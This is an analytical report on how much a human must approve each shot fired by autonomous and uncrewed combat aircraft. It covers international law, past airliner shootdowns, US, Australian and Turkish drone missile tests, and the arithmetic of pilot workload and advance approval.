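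The rules on displays and training address such errors more directly. Displays must show clearly which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. Such a display might have helped the Patriot officer in 2003 who ordered the launchers to "ready" without realising that one would fire. The directive also requires the services to reduce failures to "acceptable levels", but it gives no figure.

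### Distinction, doubt and precautions

The law of armed conflict applies even when a machine does much of the work of an attack. Its main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts a similar standard as customary law, as the lawyer Davit Khachatryan explains in the Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025). Outside armed conflict, Article 3 bis protects airliners.

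The principle of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives. An airliner is a civilian object unless its use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage.

Article 52 of the protocol requires an attacker who doubts how a normally civilian object is being used to presume that the use is civilian. The rule fits an airliner suspected of spying better than a radar contact that might be an airliner or a bomber. The Pentagon's law of war manual went further in July 2023, instructing commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

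Neither text defines doubt as a percentage. A contact with a one in three chance of being hostile, as in the base-rate example, is doubtful under any interpretation, but one with a 90 per cent chance is harder to classify. Admiral Crowe's defence of the captain of the Vincennes came close to reversing this presumption.

Article 57 requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians and to do everything feasible to verify the target. They must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

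Most of these rules were written for attacks that could harm civilians on land. For operations at sea or in the air, the same article requires "all reasonable precautions", which is somewhat weaker than "everything feasible". A 2009 manual on air and missile warfare, written by a group of experts convened by Harvard, sets a stricter standard for air combat. Under the manual, forces must take all feasible precautions to verify that an aircraft in flight is a military objective before attacking it, using the best means available given how immediate the threat is. The useful evidence it lists includes visual identification, radio replies, transponder codes, flight path and information from air traffic control.

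The duty to cancel an attack matters only while someone can still stop it. A pilot who fires a missile such as the AIM-120 soon loses that option, so nearly all the precautions have to come before launch.

### Do better sensors raise the duty of care?

In December 2025 Khachatryan argued that uncrewed wingmen will make the law more demanding for pilots. The duty to take precautions depends on the information reasonably available at the time. A pilot dodging missiles can check very little, which excuses some mistakes. A wingman such as Anduril's Fury (YFQ-44A) could fly ahead, draw enemy fire and send back a clearer picture. The pilot would then have more time and evidence, so more precautions would be feasible and fewer errors excusable. Khachatryan calls this the "accountability paradox".

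The argument is most convincing for the close visual pass. If an uncrewed jet can fly up to the contact and send back a photograph, danger to the pilot no longer justifies firing without a visual check. The commander may have no time, or may need the jet elsewhere, but would have to defend skipping the check on those grounds.

Pilots could easily use up the extra time, though. Suppose wingmen let a pilot see contacts at 100 kilometres instead of 60, and the contacts close at 600 metres a second. The pilot gains 67 seconds. If four wingmen each report a contact, as in the earlier workload example, examining them takes 60 of those seconds.

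Additional data may also fail to show whether an aircraft is civilian. In 1983, counting jet trails did not help the Soviet officers tell an RC-135 from a Boeing 747, and more precise measurements of speed and heading would not have helped either.

A commander who kept pilots ignorant to lower the standard would have a poor legal defence, because the duty to verify includes gathering information where feasible. If the commander chose not to send an available wingman, the pilot's ignorance would not excuse the commander.

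Enforcement of the higher standard is more doubtful. The official inquiry into Flight 655, for example, found no negligence, which suggests that armed forces may forgive a crew that had the right information in front of it. This does not refute Khachatryan's claim, which concerns what the law requires.

Khachatryan accepts that wingmen will sometimes fail or send false data, which pilots may believe because of automation bias. In his Lieber Institute article, he asks for new legal reviews after major software changes, override commands that arrive within a guaranteed time even under jamming, and tamper-evident records of what the pilot saw. He also wants trials with decoys and civilian traffic before anyone claims that wingmen improve precautions.

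### Reasons for reserving the decision for an officer

An officer can notice that a situation does not fit the plan. The AWACS officer who stopped an attack shortly before the Black Hawk shootdown did so partly because he suspected a trap. Software might have detected that the target was outside the zone but missed the possible trap.

People made the decision to fire in most of the airliner shootdowns since 1950, and a computer would have avoided some of their errors. The crew of the USS Vincennes reported that Iran Air Flight 655 was descending, but the ship's Aegis system never recorded a descent. Such errors are a good reason to let software block a shot, but a weaker reason to let it fire alone, because the same faulty software would misclassify the same unusual airliner from every jet that carried it, whereas pilots differ in what they notice. Requiring both the person and the software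 to agree before a weapon fires would let each catch some of the other's errors, but it would also let more real attackers through.

Reserving the decision for a human also gives investigators someone to question. The directive requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. Critics reply that a named officer may take the blame for a bad design. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Human decisions did not reliably lead to accountability in the cases. Carlucci withdrew the only letter of censure over Flight 655, and no court convicted anyone over the Black Hawk shootdown. Good records of who approved a weapon, set its limits and sent it out would also make responsibility traceable, even when nobody approved the individual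 shot.

Another reason to require human authorisation is to control escalation. An officer who sees that shooting down one intruder might start a war can hold fire and ask a superior. On Sakhalin, however, the officers pushed for an attack before the aircraft crossed the border, and a programmed ban on firing near the border would have imposed more caution than they showed. Programmed limits work for dangers that planners foresee. For unforeseen dangers, it helps to have someone who can contact a government, although an enemy whose weapons fire without approval may not leave time to do so.

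Governments also need the public's consent to use force. Trump's memorandum attributes trust in the armed forces to "an unbroken chain of command and accountability" that begins with the democratic process. Many people would find it worse for a machine than for an officer to choose to destroy an airliner, even if the result were the same. Yet the chain would remain unbroken if an elected government approved an autonomous weapon and a commander sent it into battle. Voters rarely see the rules of engagement, so their consent depends at least as much on public rules and reports to Congress as on who fires the weapon.

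The case for a human decision is weakest where approval has become a formality. Khachatryan suggests testing for this by having the system deliberately misclassify some contacts and seeing whether the operator objects. If an operator catches all 20 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate is at least 86 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Showing a rate of at least 99 per cent with the same confidence would require catching about 300 errors without a miss. The result means little if operators know when the errors are coming, as crews partly did in the early Aegis trials.

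### British and Chinese policy

According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, British policy requires "appropriate human oversight", and the wider doctrine refers to meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". The British government says in the doctrine, published in 2022, that weapons that select and attack targets without such involvement are unacceptable. The American directive does not rule out any comparable class of weapon. The difference may be small in practice, because "context-appropriate" can mean approving a shot in one situation and setting a weapon's limits beforehand in another.

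Britain joined Additional Protocol I with a declaration that the presumption of civilian status applies only where substantial doubt remains and does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. A warship's captain who believed an aircraft was attacking could rely on that declaration, even if the aircraft later proved to be an airliner.

China proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons in a 2022 paper for the UN talks, but described them narrowly. The paper lists five features: such weapons are lethal, operate without human intervention throughout the task, cannot be stopped once activated, kill indiscriminately, and can evolve beyond what people expect. On the usual reading, the ban would cover only weapons with all five. It would not cover an uncrewed jet that selected and attacked aircraft by itself if its operators could recall it. None of these three policies clearly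 requires a person to approve each air-to-air shot.

### The UN talks and the Trump–Xi meeting

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has been drafting elements of a possible agreement. The group decides by consensus, so any state can block a decision. In September 2025, 42 states told the group in a joint statement that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of its draft.

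The group's mandate ran until the convention's review conference in November 2026. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force, and a new one would bind only the states that joined it. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 to hold further consultations on these weapons, but its resolutions are not binding.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but did not explain what these would be. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control". That wording covers AI in general and does not mention the decision to fire a weapon.

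Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the two leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The two countries had put a narrower position in writing two years earlier, when President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even if the two countries wrote down what Bessent described, they would still have to decide whether a person takes part by approving each shot or by setting the weapon's limits before it takes off.

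## Collaborative combat aircraft and the pilot's consent to fire

The US Air Force has promised that a human operator will decide on every weapon release from its collaborative combat aircraft, which is more than the Pentagon's directive requires. The promise will soon apply to hundreds of aircraft. The two types in production are General Atomics' FQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44A Fury. In 2026 a prototype of each fired a missile for the first time, though neither shot had a real target.

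### Orders, numbers and controllers

In June 2026 the Air Force ordered at least 150 of the two types combined by the end of the decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The price is classified, but Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the programme, put it at no more than about a third of an F-35's, or less than roughly $30 million. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink wants 500 aircraft by 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). The eventual goal is around 1,000 aircraft of several types.

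Each aircraft runs two kinds of software. Flight autonomy keeps it stable and under control. Mission autonomy handles tactics, which Helfrich described as "what the pilot generally brings to the fight" in the Air & Space Forces Association panel *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026). The Air Force buys the mission software separately from the aircraft. Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are competing to supply it, and the Air Force expects to choose one of them in 2027. In a February 2026 flight, testers switched an aircraft from one company's mission software to another's without landing.

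The software is still immature in places. In April 2026 a YFQ-42A prototype crashed shortly after take-off in California, and the type resumed flying about six weeks later with a software fix.

According to Trevithick, F-22 pilots are due to be the first to control these aircraft from the air, followed by pilots of the F-35 and the future F-47. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit working out how to use the aircraft, told the Air & Space Forces Association's panel that "potentially dozens of different people" might interact with a single aircraft during a mission. The Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps also want to be able to pass control to one another.

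Sharing control could let whoever has the best information make a difficult decision, but information can be lost at each handover. If a warning about a nearby airliner has a 95 per cent chance of being passed on at each handover, it has an 81 per cent chance of getting through four handovers.

In early December 2026, two aircraft of each type flew about 1,785 miles (2,870 kilometres) from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed aircraft, according to *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026). Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, from Jensen's unit, had said the exercise would be the first live demonstration of the whole chain. He wanted it to answer basic questions, such as "Does the button I push to say ‘target’ work properly?" Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest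 Test Yet* calls the exercise the aircraft's largest evaluation to date.

### One shot from detection to launch

Officials have described the planned sequence in pieces, which fit together roughly like this:

1. **Planning.** Before take-off, planners give the drone a task and limits, such as the airspace it must stay in.
2. **Detection.** The drone's sensors find a contact, or another aircraft sends it a track.
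3. **Proposal.** The contact appears on a display in the fighter's cockpit, with whatever identity the system has assigned to it.
4. **Consent.** The pilot marks the contact as a target and orders the attack.
5. **Acknowledgement.** The drone reports which order it has received.
6. **Launch.** The drone flies to a firing position and releases the missile.

An airliner's safety depends mostly on the third and fourth steps. The pilot will usually be too far away to see the contact, so consent means accepting or rejecting a symbol on a display. The pilot can check the identification if the symbol comes with the transponder code, the rate of climb and any matching flight plan, but can do little except agree if it comes only with the word "hostile".

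In 2022 Brigadier General Joseph Kunkel, a planner at Air Force headquarters, imagined an airman looking at several contacts and telling the drone "live, live, die", according to DefenseScoop's *‘Live, live, die’*. Giving orders this way has the advantage that the person decides about each contact separately. Approving an attack on a whole formation at once would be faster, but it would remove those separate decisions.

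This method fails if the drone matches a word to the wrong contact. Suppose the display lists a tanker, an airliner and a bomber, and the last two change places just before the pilot answers. The "die" meant for the bomber then goes to the airliner. Engineers can prevent this by attaching each answer to a track number and having the drone repeat the target's position and height before it fires. But track numbers can also change or move to another aircraft, as the airliner's number did on the data link around the USS Vincennes.

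### Whether the promise has changed since 2022

At the same briefing, Major General Scott Jobe of Air Combat Command first said there would be "a human on the loop for the foreseeable future", then said "in or on the loop". These are different arrangements, but his example had a human in the loop. The operator would choose a particular track and tell the drone to engage it, as if the drone were an extension of the fighter's own weapons bay. Kunkel said more clearly that a person would consent to weapons leaving the aircraft.

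Jobe thought the operator might also have to approve some electronic attacks, because these could do as much harm as a missile if they went wrong. One example would be jamming an airliner's navigation near a mountain.

By July 2026, the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center had published a firmer statement that the aircraft "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that human oversight is a foundational principle of the programme. The statement has none of Jobe's qualifiers about timing, such as "right now" and "at least early on". It is only a policy, however, and a later Air Force Secretary could change it.

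In the same statement, General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, said the tests showed that the aircraft could carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". This is compatible with the promise if the parameters include one particular target. The drone would then arm the missile, manoeuvre and launch by itself, but only against the aircraft the pilot had chosen. If a pilot could instead define the parameters as a type of aircraft and an area, the drone would be choosing the target. The narrower reading fits what the Air Force has done so far, since the operator in the July test ordered an attack on a single target, but White could also have meant the broader one.

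Pilots' habits may also change what consent means. Helfrich told the panel that the first pilots to try the controls wanted all the information and control over every detail. After watching the software perform hundreds of times in simulation, they asked to see less and gave it "plays", single instructions that cover several actions. This is sensible for flying in formation but riskier for identification, because hundreds of good runs against simulated enemies give a pilot no reason to trust the software's judgement of an airliner with a failed transponder, unless the runs included such airliners.

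### What people and software did in the 2026 tests

| Test | What a person ordered or approved | What the software did | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, April | No weapon release reported | Used infrared data to fly 27 intercepts | A real T-38 jet |
| YFQ-44A, July | An attack on one target | Took in the track, flew the aircraft and launched the missile | Digital |
| YFQ-44A with an F-22, October | High-level directives | Turned them into manoeuvres and combat tasks | Simulated combat |
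| YFQ-42A, November | The launch, under Air Force policy | Details of its part not published | Digital |
| Both types at Emerald Flag, December | No results yet | No results yet | No results yet |

The July shot is the best documented. In *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*, Trevithick (2026) quotes an Anduril executive who said that the company's software "ingested a target track", an operator told the aircraft to engage, and it fired as instructed. The AIM-120 was inert, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026). The executive also described the strike as "beyond-line-of-sight" but did not specify whether he meant the operator or the target.

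The YFQ-42A fired its AIM-120 in November over the China Lake range in California, according to *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (D'Urso, 2026). *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) describes the target as digital. Before the shot, testers flew the aircraft with inert missiles to check its handling and make sure that it carried out operators' commands precisely, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile And Did It From Its Weapons* (Rogoway, 2026).

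Both shots were useful tests of the aircraft, the data link and missile release, but they could not test identification because engineers had created the target and everyone involved knew it was the one to shoot.

### The Australian and Turkish shots

Australia and Turkey had already fired at physical targets. On 8 December 2025, an MQ-28 Ghost Bat launched an AIM-120 missile over the Woomera range in South Australia and destroyed a Phoenix, a small jet-powered target drone, according to Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM* (2025). The Ghost Bat is an uncrewed jet that Boeing developed for the Australian air force.

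According to Boeing, a crewed F/A-18F fighter found and tracked the target and shared its data with the MQ-28 and an E-7A, a radar aircraft similar in purpose to the AWACS. An operator aboard the E-7A had control of the MQ-28 and authorised the attack. The MQ-28 then moved into position and fired.

Under this arrangement, the person who consents to fire is not in the nearest cockpit. The officer in the E-7A had a wider radar picture than the fighter crew and did not have to fly the aircraft, which should make it easier to ask whether a contact might be an airliner. But the officer relied on the fighter's track, so an error in that track could have misled both crews. The controllers over Iraq in 1994 also had a wide radar picture but did not use it.

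In late 2025, Turkey's Kizilelma, an uncrewed fighter built by Baykar, fired two Turkish-made Gökdoğan missiles, one of them at a physical target drone, which it hit. The Kizilelma tracked that target with its own radar, so it depended less on other aircraft than the MQ-28 did. Trevithick's summary of the test does not identify who approved the launch or what information that person had.

The American prototypes have yet to shoot down a physical target, as the Australian and Turkish aircraft have both done. Those two shots tested whether the missile would hit a moving object. They did not require anyone to pick the right aircraft out of several, because test ranges keep other traffic out and the crews expected a target drone.

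### What AI can do in air combat

In DARPA's AlphaDogfight trials in August 2020, programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s armed only with guns. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. The simulation gave the program its opponent's exact position, which real sensors do not provide. The program also made head-on gun attacks that air forces forbid in training because of the risk of collision.

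DARPA and the Air Force then moved to real aircraft. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the X-62A flew 21 test flights under software control, including mock dogfights with a crewed F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at a combined 1,200 miles an hour. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of the software during this period. The safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights. The Air Force did not publish who won. In a later project called Have Remy, an AI agent on the same aircraft flew manoeuvres to evade missiles, according to Army Recognition.

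In the April 2026 flights, the X-62A carried an infrared pod that detects other aircraft by their heat. Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). The AI agent used the pod's data to intercept a T-38 training jet 27 times in eight flights. Lockheed Martin (2026), which makes the pod, said the purpose was to show that real sensor data could guide the AI's behaviour.

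Sweden had tested something closer to the consent sequence a year earlier. In May and June 2025, the manufacturer Saab let Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, fly a Gripen E fighter three times with a pilot aboard. The agent manoeuvred for combat beyond visual range and signalled to the pilot when to fire, without any real missiles. On the third flight, the opponent was another Gripen. Saab varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and sometimes cut off the data the fighter would normally receive from a command centre.

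DARPA has also moved on to combat at longer ranges. Its Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme uses F-16s to develop software for several aircraft fighting together beyond visual range. At that distance a fighter's sensors seldom show exactly where its opponents are, so the programme is building computer models that represent the uncertainty in the sensor data.

### Telling an airliner from a bomber

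These results show that software can fly a fighter very well, but not that it can identify other aircraft. In AlphaDogfight the only other aircraft was always the enemy, and in the April 2026 flights the target was always a T-38. A program that labelled any aircraft a "T-38", even a Boeing 737, would have made no identification errors in the 27 intercepts.

*X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades, aligns human researchers with* (Kohler), the Air Force's account of the flights, describes how the agent intercepted the aircraft but does not mention identifying it. The announcements of the other trials give no misidentification rate either. Air forces may have measured one and kept it secret, since it could show an enemy how to pass as an airliner.

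A useful test would include airliners, bombers, and tankers built on airliner airframes, all seen from several angles. Some of the airliners would be late, off course or flying with a failed transponder, because those are the ones people have shot down. The main result would be how often the software classified an airliner as hostile.

Such a test needs many cases. If software makes no mistakes in *n* independent cases, its true error rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. Even 27 perfect identifications of different aircraft would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 10 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would require identifying about 3,000 airliners without an error. The April flights averaged a little over three intercepts each, so at that pace the test would take nearly 900 flights.

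Recorded data would be much cheaper. Thousands of airliners fly every day, and a test aircraft could record them with its radar and infrared sensors from a safe distance. Engineers could then run each new version of the software on the recordings. Unusual cases would be harder to record, so engineers would probably have to simulate many of them.

Frequent updates make repeat testing more important. Jensen would like crews to report a problem after a flight and have a corrected version the next morning. That could remove a dangerous fault quickly, but it could also introduce one, so the new version would need to be tested again on the 3,000 cases that the old version passed.

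### How many seconds each request gets

In 2023 the Air Force planned to buy 1,000 of these drones, two for each of 500 fighters (Rosenberg, 2024, *AFA 2024*). Later proposals range from three to eight per fighter. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, who warned in December 2026 about drowning people in data, also said the mental load on operators was already "literally overwhelming". Jensen had called the burden of managing the drones "quite high" in February, though he expected better software to reduce it.

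Suppose that each drone asks the pilot for a decision once a minute on average, at random times, and that the pilot needs 10 seconds to examine each request. Requests from *n* drones then take up a share *r* = 10*n*/60 of the pilot's time. By a standard result of queueing theory, a new request waits on average

10 × *r* / (2 × (1 − *r*)) seconds

before the pilot starts to look at it. The last column of the table adds the 10 seconds of examination and assumes that each contact is closing at 600 metres a second.

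| Drones | Share of the pilot's time | Average wait | Distance closed before an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 2.5 s | 7.5 km |
| 3 | 50% | 5 s | 9 km |
| 4 | 67% | 10 s | 12 km |
| 5 | 83% | 25 s | 21 km |
| 6 or more | 100% or more | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

A third drone adds 2.5 seconds to the wait, and a fifth adds 15. With six, the pilot falls further and further behind.

The table also leaves out the pilot's other work. If flying and watching for threats take half of the pilot's time, each request takes 20 seconds of elapsed time, and three drones per pilot, the lowest of the later ratios, are enough to fill every minute.

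In practice, pilots would hurry instead of letting requests pile up. With eight drones and half their attention available, they would have 3.75 seconds for each request. That may be long enough to read a label and press a button, but it is too short to ask an airborne controller about a contact and wait for the reply. Pilots would therefore skip the check most likely to save an airliner among the first.

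Cropsey proposes making each decision simple and largely intuitive. This could help a great deal if designers choose the right evidence to show, such as the indicator of climb or descent that Matt Jaffe wanted for Aegis. But designers can also simplify a display by leaving out conflicting evidence, such as a civil transponder code on a contact that the software has labelled hostile.

### Whether the pilot is a bottleneck

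Supporters of more autonomy argue that requiring a person to approve every shot will limit how fast the whole force can fight. The Air Force wants hundreds of drones because it cannot afford as many crewed fighters, and one pilot has to handle requests to fire from several drones. An enemy whose drones fire without approval could shoot first, and jamming could stop the requests from reaching the pilot. Cropsey, who did not propose removing the pilot, described the aim as "faster, better, more lethal decisions" and compared the speed he wanted to the speed of light.

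The argument is strongest when contacts appear suddenly and in large numbers. In many other engagements, the pilot can decide while the drone is still moving into range. Suppose a missile is effective at 50 kilometres, the drone and the contact are closing at 600 metres a second, and the pilot needs 10 seconds to decide. If the drone detects the contact at 60 kilometres, it takes nearly 17 seconds to get within range, so the decision does not delay the shot. If it detects the contact at 52 kilometres, it is in range after about 3 seconds, and waiting for consent delays the shot by almost 7. An opponent that fires without approval could use those seconds to shoot first, and might destroy the drone or the crewed fighter it is protecting.

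Commanders can also add people. The E-7A in the Australian test carried several operators, and a ground centre can have more. If two people share the requests from six drones equally, each has as much work as one person with three drones, and the average wait falls back to about 5 seconds.

Software that can block a shot but not approve one could also reduce the number of requests for the pilot's consent, for example by screening out every contact that matches an airline flight. Wrongly screening out an enemy aircraft would let it through for a while, but would not destroy an airliner.

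Cropsey qualified his call for speed. He said he tells his team, "Speed kills, wear a seatbelt," meaning that they should move faster without being reckless.

### Approval in advance

Another proposal is for the pilot or a commander to approve attacks beforehand, within a set area and time. An order might allow a drone to shoot down any fighter of one model inside a box 50 kilometres wide during the next ten minutes. The drone would not need further approval, so neither a busy pilot nor a jammed link would delay it. Under the Pentagon's directive, a drone operating under such an order would count as an autonomous weapon. The arrangement would also break the Air Force's promise as most people would understand it, because no person would decide on each weapon release.

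A commander on the ground who approves engagements within a box of airspace in advance still exercises judgement, and may do so better than a pilot with four seconds to decide. The commander could consult flight plans and civil controllers for half an hour before approving the box. But airliners keep moving, so one could enter the box after the check.

An airliner at 250 metres a second covers 150 kilometres in ten minutes. To be sure that none will enter the box, the commander has to check everything within 150 kilometres of its edges. For a square box with sides of length *L*, an approval that lasts for a time *t*, and airliners flying at speed *v*, the area to check is

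*L*² + 4*Lvt* + π(*vt*)².

| Approval lasts | Distance an airliner can fly | Area to check | Compared with the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 15 km | 6,200 km² | 2.5 times |
| 5 minutes | 75 km | 35,000 km² | 14 times |
| 10 minutes | 150 km | 103,000 km² | 41 times |
| 30 minutes | 450 km | 729,000 km² | 291 times |

An approval that lasts half an hour requires checking for airliners across an area about twice the size of Germany. The check also has to cover every airport from which an airliner might take off before the approval ends. A shorter approval is much easier to check, but one that expires after a minute is of little use if the drone loses its link.

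The risk to civil traffic depends on how many airliners enter the box and how often the software mistakes one for a target. Suppose the box lies across a busy airway, five airliners pass through in ten minutes, and the software misidentifies one airliner in 1,000. The expected number of airliners attacked per approval is 5 × 0.001 = 0.005, or one for every 200 approvals. An air force that gave 20 such approvals a day would attack an average of one airliner every ten days.

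Closing the airspace first reduces the risk far more than a modest improvement in the software would. If only one airliner strays into the box for every 100 approvals, the same error rate gives one attack in 100,000 approvals. That figure is probably too optimistic, because an airliner inside a closed area is likely to have lost its navigation, radio or transponder and may be much harder for the software to identify than a normal flight. If the software misidentifies one in ten such airliners, the risk rises to one attack in 1,000 approvals.

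The protection a pilot's consent adds depends on how many of the software's mistakes the pilot catches. In the busy airway, a pilot who catches 90 per cent of them would reduce the risk from one attack in 200 ten-minute periods to one in 2,000. An overloaded pilot who catches only half would reduce it to one in 400. Consent given in a few seconds may therefore protect an airliner little more than approval in advance, even though the rules would describe the two very differently.

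Some conditions can exclude airliners without having to identify them. No airliner in service flies faster than sound, and even with a strong tailwind its speed over the ground rarely exceeds 370 metres a second. An order that covered only contacts faster than 400 metres a second would protect airliners as long as the radar measured their speed correctly. It would also exclude most bombers, many drones and any cruising fighter. The measurement can be wrong, as it was in 1983, when the Soviet plot showed Flight 007 covering 14 nautical miles in its last minute before the attack, or about 430 metres a second. The drone would need to confirm the speed over several radar sweeps, preferably with a second sensor.

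The drone also has to stay inside its box. In April 2026, in a project called HAVE HOLIDAYS, the X-62A's testers evaluated safety rules that stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by its operators. Such rules could keep a drone in its box, but they do not control a missile after launch. A missile fired near the edge at a target 30 kilometres away may leave the box before its own radar switches on. Planners therefore have to clear airliners from a wider area than the one where the drone is allowed to fire.
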